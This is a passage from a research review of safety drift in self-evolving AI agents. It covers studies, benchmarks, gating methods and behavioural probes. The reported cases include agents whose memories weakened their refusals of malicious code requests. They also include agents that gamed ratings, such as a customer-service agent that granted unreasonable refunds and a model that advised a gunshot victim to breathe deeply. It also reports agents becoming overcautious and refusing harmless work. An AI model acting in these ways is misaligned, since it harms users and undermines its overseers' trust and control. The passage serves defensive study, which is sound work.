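When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate experiment, two combinations still did harm in 16% of cases without malicious tasks. These figures cover harm that nobody asked the agent to do. Harmless experience can also make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request.

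### Weaker refusals and rewarded shortcuts

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this kind of change "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B practise on real software faults for three rounds, and it kept a memory of the strategies it had distilled. They then tested it on 160 requests for malicious code, with and without that memory.

Without the memory, the agent refused all but one of the requests (99.4%). With the memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced code harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Its success rate on 50 repair tasks rose from 46% to 60%. Chance could explain part of that seven-task gain, but not the loss of 72 refusals.

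The researchers also tested whether past ratings lead models to take shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings that followed. In one medical history, reassurance had received better ratings than sending people to hospital. Given this history, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 sent the user to hospital and explained why the old ratings did not apply.

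None of the seven models acted unsafely without the histories. When the models were given the histories, an automated judge in one run rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 as unsafe. The researchers designed the histories to favour the shortcut, so these numbers measure how strongly a model follows a biased memory, not how often memories become biased.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B build up memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

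Self-training had a more gradual effect. In Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems, solves them, and learns from running the code. The researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found a steady decline, although the problems contained nothing harmful. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics benchmark, so here too the update would have looked like an improvement on a test of ability.

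The evidence that change is sudden in memory and gradual in weights comes from few runs, and the refund experiment used only ten queries. But a single rating apparently changed the agent in that experiment, so with monthly tests a change could go unnoticed for weeks. Testing at every promotion is safer.

The type of training also mattered. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gave safe responses to 63.5% of harmful requests. When the researchers instead trained the starting model to imitate the correct solutions collected during that process, it gave safe responses to 52.25%. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The reason may be that many of the solutions came from later versions of the model.

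### Memories from harmless tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* leaves open whether the content of the memories weakened refusals or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected memories only from harmless web and household tasks, and their models' weights never changed. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each agent carried out before and after it received a fixed memory of workflows:

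| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
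| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so Claude's increase is six tasks. But all 21 figures rose, which would be very unlikely without a real effect.

The memories look harmless. In one household case, the agent was asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved advice to identify and activate key components, such as lighting. It cited this advice, planned to light the candle, and put it in the cabinet. Advice about how to complete tasks rarely covers when to stop, and the agents became less safe when they retrieved more of it at once.

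Zhao and colleagues checked the effect of prompt length by replacing the memories with uninformative instructions of the same length. In a second experiment, where agents added memories as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART tasks with no memory, 51% with memories and 38% with the uninformative instructions. Four other models showed the same pattern, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase.

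Part of the increase may reflect greater competence. The researchers found that in 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the required format. An agent that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look safer than it is, so a good test records refusals separately from failed attempts.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested safety every 20 steps in the household setting and every 10 on the web. Safety fell sharply in the early steps and then stayed low, and no model returned to its starting level. They also ran Qwen3-32B on web tasks for more than 800 steps, and the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from about 52% to over 55%. With 657 test cases, a three-point rise is weak evidence that safety kept declining, but there was no sign of recovery.

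### What the remedies cost

Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the 50 repair tasks, so the instruction did not measurably reduce its repair performance, but it restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. In the cases about ratings, a similar instruction cut unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

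Repairing the weights was harder. After self-training, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 59.5% of harmful requests. Further training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised this only to 62.75%, and required extra computation and human supervision.

Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. Records of refusing those tasks largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents then refused too much and completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Records of completing the harmful tasks made safety worse, and a mixture of the two kinds of record gave results in between.

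Mao and colleagues built a filter called SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that an edited skill is still useful. The researchers compared both with a filter that considered only usefulness, on 150 harmless tasks in fresh sessions:

| Filter | Tasks with harm | Tasks where the agent loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
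|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

The usefulness filter prevented most of the harm. It left 12 harmful tasks, compared with six under SafeEvolve, and that difference could be chance. But the agent with the filter still loaded unsafe skills in nearly a third of tasks, so its safety depended on the model not following them. SafeEvolve removed most of those skills but reduced completed work by almost 13 points. SafeEvolve-UP recovered nearly all of that loss but completed far fewer tasks than the agent with the usefulness filter.

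### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

A developer can also measure how much a lesson changes an agent before deciding whether the change is good. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines interference as the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after an update. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One simple divergence is total variation:

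divergence = ½ × Σ |new probability − old probability|

The sum runs over the possible actions. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the agent now does only things it never did before.

In the invented tests, the billing agent asked before changing a tax rate 95% of the time without the lesson and 55% with it. In the other runs it made the change at once, so the divergence is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40. Suppose the lesson also cuts needless questions about address corrections from 50% to 10%, which is another divergence of 0.40. If 2% of requests concern tax rates, 30% concern addresses, and nothing else changes, then:

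interference = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0 = 0.128

Of this total, 0.12 is the improvement users wanted and only 0.008 is the dangerous change. A limit on total interference would therefore mostly penalise the improvement. An average over ordinary requests also gives little weight to rare situations, however serious they are. Tests need to include those situations deliberately and specify which changes are acceptable.

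Inhar's definition is more useful for deciding where to store a lesson. If an update doesn't change which notes the agent retrieves, interference depends on how often the agent retrieves the changed part of its memory. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so changing a note that the agent reads in 5% of sessions can cause interference of at most 0.05. Changing a line in the default file can cause interference of up to 1 because the agent loads that file in every session.

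### Probes before and after each promotion

A behavioural probe is a test situation with a known set of acceptable responses. A small set for the billing agent might include:

| Situation | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| A salesperson asks for a tax rate of 21% | Check the official rate or ask the finance manager |
| A failing test blocks a release, and the user wants it switched off | Leave the test on and report the failure |
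| A user asks the agent to hide an overcharge from a customer | Refuse |
| A user asks for a spelling correction on a draft invoice | Make the correction without asking |

The last probe is there to detect an agent that has become too cautious. Developers could use the probes as a gate in the staged pipeline as follows:

1. Before the agent learns anything, write the probes, run each one many times, and save the results as a record of the original agent.
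2. When a lesson comes up for promotion, run the same probes from the same saved state on the current agent, on the agent with the new lesson, and on a copy with no memory. Check that the agent actually loads the lesson where it applies.
3. Reject the lesson if unsafe responses rise by more than a set amount compared with the current agent or the original one, or if they exceed a fixed maximum. Any case of hiding an overcharge might be enough to reject it.
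4. If the lesson passes, save the current version of the memory before promoting it. If a later probe fails, restore the last version that passed and review whatever the agent did in the meantime.

Comparing the agent with its memory-free copy separates the effect of the lessons from that of other changes. If a new version of the model makes the agent start switching off tests, the copy will probably do so too, and deleting lessons will not help. While the model and its instructions stay the same, the copy's results should match those saved from the original agent.

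Developers should keep the probe sessions out of the agent's logs, or they may become lessons at the next review. Developers should also hold back some probes, because a lesson revised until it passes may fit only the probes used to test it. Shao and colleagues recommend automatic safety tests before an update takes effect, saved versions to return to, and human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals.

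A fixed set of probes covers only situations that someone thought of. DoppelVet, a system from Duan and colleagues, does not need a list of situations. It searches for an alternative to the proposed update that earns exactly the same task results but behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same state and asks a language model twice which is less safe, switching the order in which they are shown. If the two answers disagree, or if it finds no such alternative, DoppelVet does not apply the update.

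In grid worlds like the one with the sushi, the researchers put 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updating. With a gate based on task results, 30.4% of them became less safe at some point, compared with 0.4% under DoppelVet, which also kept about 90% of the safe updates. The results in simulated customer service were much less clear. Agents broke policy in 34 of 176 conversations when DoppelVet chose their memories and in 40 when the original gate did, a difference that could easily be chance. The grid worlds are small enough for a computer to try every possible program, which can't be done with memories because there are too many ways to word them.

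### Small changes that add up

Limiting how much each update can change an agent does not limit the total change over many updates. Suppose the billing agent asks before changing a tax rate 95% of the time, and the gate rejects any lesson that lowers this by more than three points. Ten lessons that each lower it by two points will all pass, and the agent will then ask only 75% of the time. If the gate also rejects any lesson that would put the agent more than five points below its original 95%, it will stop the third lesson, which would bring the total drop to six points.

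*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes a related sequence of checks for robots, including a limit on the size of each update and a rule that an update must not weaken protected safety skills. Such a rule would prevent a slow decline if the tests could detect every small loss, but they usually cannot. A conventional statistical test needs about 2,200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 5% to 7%, but only about 140 for a rise from 5% to 15%. A developer limited to a few hundred runs will miss most of the individual steps but should notice the accumulated change when comparing the current agent with the original.

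Several lessons may have contributed to the drift by the time the probes detect it. The developer can remove half of the lessons promoted since the start, run the probes again, and keep narrowing the search. This works best when one or two lessons caused most of the change. If twenty lessons each push the agent slightly towards finishing tasks, the developer may need to add something to offset them, such as a rule about when to ask, or rebuild the lessons from the records.

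Even a good gate lets some harmful updates through. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate that tries to refute each proposed memory before the agent keeps it. Its best settings improved the agent by 9% to 12% with a harmful-update rate of 2.5% to 4.5%, and typically needed 20 to 40 checks per proposal.

### Lasting drift, old faults and wanted change

Learning slowly does not by itself prevent drift. Mao and colleagues varied when malicious tasks appeared in the learning sequence for two of their combinations. During learning, the agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks when the malicious tasks came early and 19.8% when they came late. Harm in the final fresh session was about the same in both cases. Malicious tasks that came late had less time to affect the agents' behaviour, but the agents were no safer after learning from them.

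Slow consolidation can also make drift last longer. A lesson that survives several stages reaches more sessions, and people may trust it more because it has passed many tests. If those tests measured only task success, the extra trust has no basis. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, mixing harmless experience into the same update didn't remove the unsafe skills, because the unsafe step stayed in place while the rest of the skill improved. If developers train such a skill into the weights, they can no longer simply delete it. The delay before consolidation helps only if someone uses it to test behaviour.

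Keeping an agent stable also preserves any faults it started with. Qwen3-8B carried out 65 of the 100 harmful BrowserART tasks before it had any memory. A gate that allowed a rise of five points from the original agent would accept 70, while a gate that limited change in either direction might reject a new lesson that reduced the number to 40. The procedure therefore needs a fixed maximum for unsafe responses, and its other limits should apply only to changes for the worse. The probes for ordinary requests then have to catch an agent that becomes safer by refusing nearly everything.

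Some changes in behaviour are intended. The finance manager might decide that the agent may apply officially published tax rates without asking, so behaviour that used to fail a probe would now be correct. Someone with authority over tax rates should approve the new expected response, and the agent should not be able to edit it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a complete record of updates can still miss drift if the criterion for choosing updates has also changed. Developers should therefore keep the old probe, record who replaced it and why, and test the limits of the new permission. For example, the agent should still ask if the only source for a new rate is a salesperson.

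### From simulated drift to deployed agents

Some figures on drift that sound widely applicable come from simulations in which no agent ran. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates 847 workflows carried out by teams of agents. It combines 12 measures, such as the choice of tools and the length of answers, into an index where 1 means perfect stability. It takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline and flags drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. In the simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

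These numbers follow from how Rath modelled the agents, so a developer cannot use them to predict when a real agent will drift or how badly. The baseline and the repeated measurements are still sensible, but the index is poor at detecting changes in conduct. None of its 12 measures records refusals. The rate at which people have to overrule the agents counts for a fifteenth of the total, so even if it went from best to worst, the index would fall by only 0.07. From a typical starting value of 0.94, that would not trigger the alarm.

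The experiments by Shao and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence because they used real models with real memories, but they still differ from deployment. Their agents stored lessons without a safety gate, and no supervisor corrected them. Most of the safety tests used openly harmful requests, which a billing agent seldom receives, and many of the models are now old. Drift could also be worse in deployment, where an agent may run for years and users may reward shortcuts every day. The experiments therefore give a reasonable warning about the direction of the effect, but its size in any particular agent is unknown.

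Developers can narrow this gap by copying a deployed agent's memory into a test environment and running the probes there. The requests would still be artificial, but the agent would use the same model, lessons and retrieval search as in daily use.

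## Measuring what slow, gated learning costs

Running task tests and drift probes on every lesson takes time and compute, and the agent has to work without the lesson in the meantime. The tests will also reject some true lessons. A gate makes an agent less capable if these losses outweigh the harm it prevents, and most benchmarks measure only part of this comparison.

### Four costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. The harm depends on how often the agent would have used the lesson while waiting for it, so a long wait can do little harm. If the invoice test fails once a month, keeping the lesson about it in quarantine for a week will usually do no harm. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) measured this effect on a stream of tasks that cycled through 16 stored facts, using each once every 16 tasks. When the system refreshed its memory at least that often, every update arrived before the agent next needed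 it, and an agent that always trusted its memory was right 93.0% of the time. With gaps of 32 to 192 tasks between refreshes, outdated facts stayed in memory through several uses.

A gate also rejects some good lessons, because its tests are noisy. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run in which the researchers recorded the gate's decisions without enforcing them. The gate would have rejected two of three updates because scores appeared to drop by 10.4 and 6.2 points. But those two updates did no visible harm on a separate set of tasks, where the memory scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above its starting version after each of the three updates.

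Gating also takes compute. If a gate tests a lesson in 20 trial runs, and the lesson goes on to serve 50 sessions of similar length, the tests add 40% to the compute those sessions use. An agent that proposes a lesson after every session would use 20 times as much compute on testing as on work, so developers can't test every lesson this way. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes a gate that uses less compute by checking the predictions of candidate lessons against what happens in ordinary sessions. The session that produced a lesson does not count as evidence for it, and a lesson can earn at most one verdict per session. The default thresholds are two trials and a precision of 67%. This method saves test runs, but lessons take longer to pass the gate. A gate can also offset some of the compute it uses by keeping the memory small. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), a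 gated agent used 0.77 to 0.94 million tokens per trial, while an ungated one with a bloated store of skills used up to 1.30 million.

The remaining drawback is that distilling records loses detail, with or without a gate, as in the forced-rewriting experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A gate can catch a lesson that has lost an important condition only if one of the gate's tests depends on that condition.

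### Gain, transfer and forgetting

To measure what an agent has learned, researchers compare it with a memory-free copy. *PAST-Bench* (2026) holds the model, prompt, tools, context window, output limits and method of compressing context fixed within each pair, so that only access to saved material differs. The gain is then:

gain = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

*R* is the agent's average score, *R*₀ is the copy's, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the best possible score. If the copy averages 0.6, the agent averages 0.7 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.25, meaning the agent has made a quarter of the possible improvement.

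Gain on familiar tasks can come from remembering answers. Transfer uses tasks that played no part in the learning:

transfer = agent's score on unseen tasks − copy's score on the same tasks

An agent can also gain on its latest tasks while losing older abilities. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), agents rewrote their own harnesses to do better on one benchmark and then on another. After they had adapted to SWT-Bench, which is about writing tests for software, they could solve almost none of the SWE-Bench repair tasks. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, measure such losses by testing old tasks again at intervals:

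forgetting = average of (best result so far on an old task − latest result on it)

This formula overstates forgetting when results depend partly on chance. Suppose an agent's memory never changes and it solves each old task half the time. After two tests, it will have solved 75% of the tasks at least once but only 50% on the latest test, so the formula gives 25 points of forgetting. After four tests, it gives 44. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grew with more updates, and some of that growth could come from taking the best of more results. Applying the same formula to the memory-free copy would show roughly how much of the measured forgetting is noise.

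### A break-even calculation

The following assumed numbers put delay and wrong rejections on the same scale as the harm a gate prevents:

- A lesson is right with probability *p*. A right lesson adds 2 successes per session and a wrong one costs 4.
- Each lesson matters for 50 sessions.
- The gate holds a lesson back for 5 sessions, rejects 10% of right lessons and lets through 20% of wrong ones.

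The expected totals per lesson are:

learning at once = 50 × (2*p* − 4(1 − *p*)) = 300*p* − 200

learning with the gate = 45 × (0.9 × 2*p* − 0.2 × 4(1 − *p*)) = 117*p* − 36

The difference breaks down like this:

| Successes per lesson (assumed inputs) | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning at once | 10 | 85 |
| Right lessons delayed | −7 | −9.5 |
| Right lessons rejected | −6.3 | −8.55 |
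| Wrong lessons stopped or delayed | +49.2 | +8.2 |
| Learning with the gate | 45.9 | 75.15 |

The two policies are equal when *p* is about 0.90. The harm from the gate hardly changes between the two columns, but its benefit is six times as large when 30% of lessons are wrong as when 5% are. Developers could estimate how often their agent's lessons are wrong by carefully checking a random sample.

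If someone always removes a wrong lesson after it has been active for 10 sessions, the break-even point falls to about 0.63. The calculation also leaves out the resources used for testing, which would lower the break-even point further.

### Why a fast store makes waiting cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that the agent gets nothing from an experience until the lesson passes the gate, but the agent could search the raw record immediately. If the record supplies 80% of a correct lesson's benefit during the five-session delay, this adds 5 × 2 × 0.8 × *p* successes. At *p* = 0.95, that is 7.6 more successes, which brings the gated total to 82.75. The break-even point rises to about 0.94.

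A record can be useful immediately because it contains a smaller claim than a lesson. Monday's log records that the data was old and that a reload fixed the test that day. The agent can compare those circumstances with today's without accepting a general rule about invoice failures. The hippocampus has a similar role in the theory of McClelland and colleagues.

The record also remains available when the gate wrongly rejects a lesson. If it supplies 80% of the benefit in those cases too, the gated agent gains another 6.84 successes at *p* = 0.95 and overtakes the agent that learns at once. But then an agent that keeps only records deserves the same assumption:

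| Successes per lesson (assumed inputs) | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons at once | 10 | 85 |
| Gated lessons without the record | 45.9 | 75.2 |
| Record only | 56 | 76 |
| Gated lessons and the record | 56.5 | 89.6 |

At *p* = 0.7, adding gated lessons to the record yields half an additional success, which is probably too small a gain to justify the testing. At *p* = 0.95, it yields almost 14. So a gate can block wrong lessons well and still add little if most of the lessons it receives are poor and the records are easy to use.

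The result depends almost entirely on the 80% figure. It could be higher when a task asks for a particular fact, since the log searches by Yang and colleagues found such facts almost every time. It will be much lower for a rule that the agent doesn't think to look for. The calculation also assumes that the records behind wrong lessons do no harm, but an agent can also misread a record.

### Continual Learning Bench

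*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measures gain most directly. Its six sequences contain 301 problems in total, including software repairs in one codebase, sales forecasts, and poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Each sequence has a regularity that an agent can discover only through experience. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose table and column names are deliberately obscure. It may run up to 15 queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

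The simplest system, plain in-context learning, keeps the entire history in the model's context. Others have the model maintain a notepad, extract facts with Mem0, or build up a playbook with ACE. Two are commercial coding agents that compress their context as it grows. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems as the original study. These are its figures for two of the models:

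| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
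| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |

Gain compares each system with the same system without memory, while reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory. Plain context had the highest reward with both models. Mem0 had a larger gain than plain context with GPT-5.4, but the difference means little because the original study's margins of error for these two systems are about 6 and 9 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a larger gain than plain context, though both gains were poor.

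These results support keeping the raw history, at least while it fits in the model's context. The longest sequence has 120 problems, but a year of work on billing software would not fit in any current model's context. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may use notes better. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement of that model, reports that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

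Asawa and colleagues also split each gain at the points where the tasks changed. Gain on the first problem after a change counts as stability, because the agent has only earlier knowledge to use, and gain on later problems as plasticity. (Ding and Wu used the same names for scores of whether a memory system keeps or updates single facts.) The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable gain, and plain context and Claude Code had the most plastic gain. Plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stable gain, so its history helped mainly while the tasks stayed the same. Distilled notes may therefore be more useful in a long job with many changes than the overall ranking suggests.

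### Continual-ARC

A working agent often meets the same kind of job again after a long gap. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) reproduces this with a stream of 200 puzzles. The puzzles use 25 rules for changing one coloured grid into another, and each rule comes up eight times with a fresh grid, so an agent can't reuse an old answer. For each puzzle, the agent can request up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong attempts, each of which adds one penalty point. If it never solves the puzzle, it gets the full 16 penalty points.

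At the end, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on 100 fresh grids that use the 25 known rules and on 100 puzzles with new rules. On each test they calculate:

share saved = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

*U* is the share of the points budget that the agent uses, and *U*₀ is the share used by a copy that loses its memory before every puzzle. During the stream, the denominator of the learning score changes to *U*₀ − *U**, which makes the score (*U*₀ − *U*)/(*U*₀ − *U**). Here *U** is the share used by an agent that spends the usual points the first time it meets a rule and none on that rule afterwards. If the copy uses 40% of its budget, an agent with perfect memory would use 5%, and the actual agent uses 26%, then it has learned 14/35, or 40%, of what it could have.

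On the known rules, the share saved was:

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever notes it chooses to save | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Notes, with instructions to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Demonstrations, replayed automatically | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Programs, with instructions to write, check and reuse them | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Programs, saved and reused automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |

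Replaying old demonstrations worked better than letting either model take notes. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six entries per puzzle and chose them before the puzzle was known. GLM was shown the relevant rule on 40 of 154 occasions.

The instructions to save programs included a simple gate, since they told the agent to check each program against the demonstrations before saving it. Compared with instructions to save liberally, they nearly tripled GLM's savings. GPT-6 Luna also did better with them in all three harnesses tested, with savings of 0.62 to 0.72 instead of 0.07 to 0.42. Checking doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the instructions also told the agent to turn lessons into runnable programs and advised it on how to play. Qwen gained nothing measurable from them on its own.

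No harness method that stored notes or programs saved a measurable amount on new rules. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM saved 0.29. It saved 0.40 when the model learned from two users with 25 different rules each, and 0.39 with four users. Part of the improvement came from Qwen learning to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52. In this domain, a gate on text lessons could not have reduced transfer much, because the lessons provided almost none, but a gate that held lessons back from the weights could have reduced it a good deal.

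### What a single score hides

Dong and colleagues tested eight memory arrangements on six sets of tasks. In the simulated household ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-8B had these success rates:

| Memory | During the stream | On unseen chores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 75.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| ExpeL, one attempt per chore | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| G-Memory | 62.9% | 70.8% |
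| ExpeL, several attempts per chore | 79.3% | 62.5% |

A developer choosing by the middle column would pick ExpeL with several attempts, which scored 26 points above no memory there but 12.5 points below it on unseen chores. Much of the 26-point gain may come from the extra attempts. The unseen set seems to have only 24 chores, so the 12.5-point drop is a difference of three chores, but none of the four memories helped on that set. Results on other tasks were more mixed, and on a programming benchmark this version of ExpeL improved both scores.

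An average can also hide a decline. Agent Workflow Memory's running average on the household stream was 100% at one point but ended at 51.4%. A running average can easily be perfect over only a few tasks, so luck or an easy start may explain some of the fall.

Dong and colleagues also retested the model on a task right after it had saved a lesson from that task. Scores often rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. The model had already solved many of these tasks, which left less room for improvement, but an update that doesn't help on the task it came from would have trouble passing a gate based on measured benefit.

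Among these memory methods, simple retrieval used more than four times as many tokens as no memory, ExpeL with several attempts used 7.4 times as many, and a method called DC-RS used 36 times as many without doing much better than methods that used fewer. Given 36 times its usual tokens, a model without memory could make many more attempts at each task, so comparisons at unequal token budgets can make memory look better than it is.

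### Sessions without resets

In *No Reset*, Romain Froger and colleagues (2026) turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which agents carry over more than notes: the conversation, files and earlier actions also persist. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors built up. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on other kinds of task. Voss gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

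Starting afresh is not always better. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses and reset their working environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent scored badly without one and hurt on tasks where it scored well. This pattern is plausible, since a reset removes both mistakes and useful work. But grouping tasks by their scores without a reset exaggerates the pattern, because an agent that had unusually bad luck on a task would tend to score higher on any second run.

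*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents with and without saved state, at a fixed budget. With saved state, all five made progress faster on average, mainly because they reached a working solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better. If most of the benefit of memory is a quicker start, the delay from a gate will reduce average performance over a stream more than it reduces final performance.

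### Gated and ungated learning at equal budgets

None of the benchmarks above compares gated with ungated learning while keeping everything else the same. The closest of the studies that follow memory over changing tasks is by Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*. They gave three methods for improving a harness 200 trial runs each on 12 hard command-line tasks, then added 10 new tasks and gave each method another 200 runs. The method RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. GEPA and Meta Harness lack this rule. Each agent tried every task twice, and the percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of successes:

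| Agent | First 12 tasks (24 trials) | All 22 tasks before the second round (44 trials) | All 22 tasks after it (44 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

RELAI-VCL came first at every stage, but it finished only two trials ahead of GEPA. GEPA fell below the unchanged agent by only one trial, a drop Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Better evidence of overfitting is that GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, with lessons named after particular tasks. Besides the gate, the methods also differ in what they could edit. GEPA could edit only prompts and Meta Harness only code, while RELAI-VCL could edit prompts, code, tools, memory and skills. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Each method had the same number of runs, but the runs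 may have used different numbers of tokens.

*GRASP* (2026) tests the gate itself more cleanly, using an agent that accepts a change to its skills only after the change passes checks on held-out tasks. The agent scored 88.8% with the gate, while two versions that ran all the same checks but ignored the results scored 70.8% and 67.2%. The checks used the same amount of computing in all three versions, so the improvement must come from acting on the results. However, other learning methods scored no higher than 62.2% even with a gate added, so the quality of the proposed changes matters too. Allowing the GRASP agent only to add skills, and never to change or remove them, lowered its score by 8.6 points. Zhang and colleagues found that free rewriting did harm, but their agents had no gate to catch bad rewrites.

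Other comparisons found an effect in the same direction. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) follows an agent working on the software project Pygments. With validation, the agent's memory stopped growing at 26 items, and it resolved 92.3% of tasks at the end. Without validation, its memory reached 453 items, and the share of tasks it resolved fell from an early peak to 80.0%. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, the ungated agent improved for three rounds, but its performance had collapsed by the fifth. Replaying held-out tasks was the most valuable part of the gate, and removing it lowered performance by 10 points.

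*EASE* (2026) tested whether gates help by choosing well or simply by keeping the memory small. It trained a model to manage skills, using gates to select which of the model's decisions it should learn from. Removing the gates lowered performance by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Replacing them with a random choice that admitted the same share of decisions gave results no better than having no gates, so in that system the benefit came from choosing well.

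### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would combine these controls with raw records, changing tasks and tests of behaviour. It needs at least six agents, all with the same model and starting harness:

| Agent | What it can use | What it is there to show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-free | Nothing from earlier sessions | The baseline for gain |
| Records only | A searchable log | Whether lessons are worth writing |
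| Lessons at once | The log and every new lesson | What an agent gains by not waiting |
| Gated lessons | The log and lessons that pass the gate | The effect of the full procedure |
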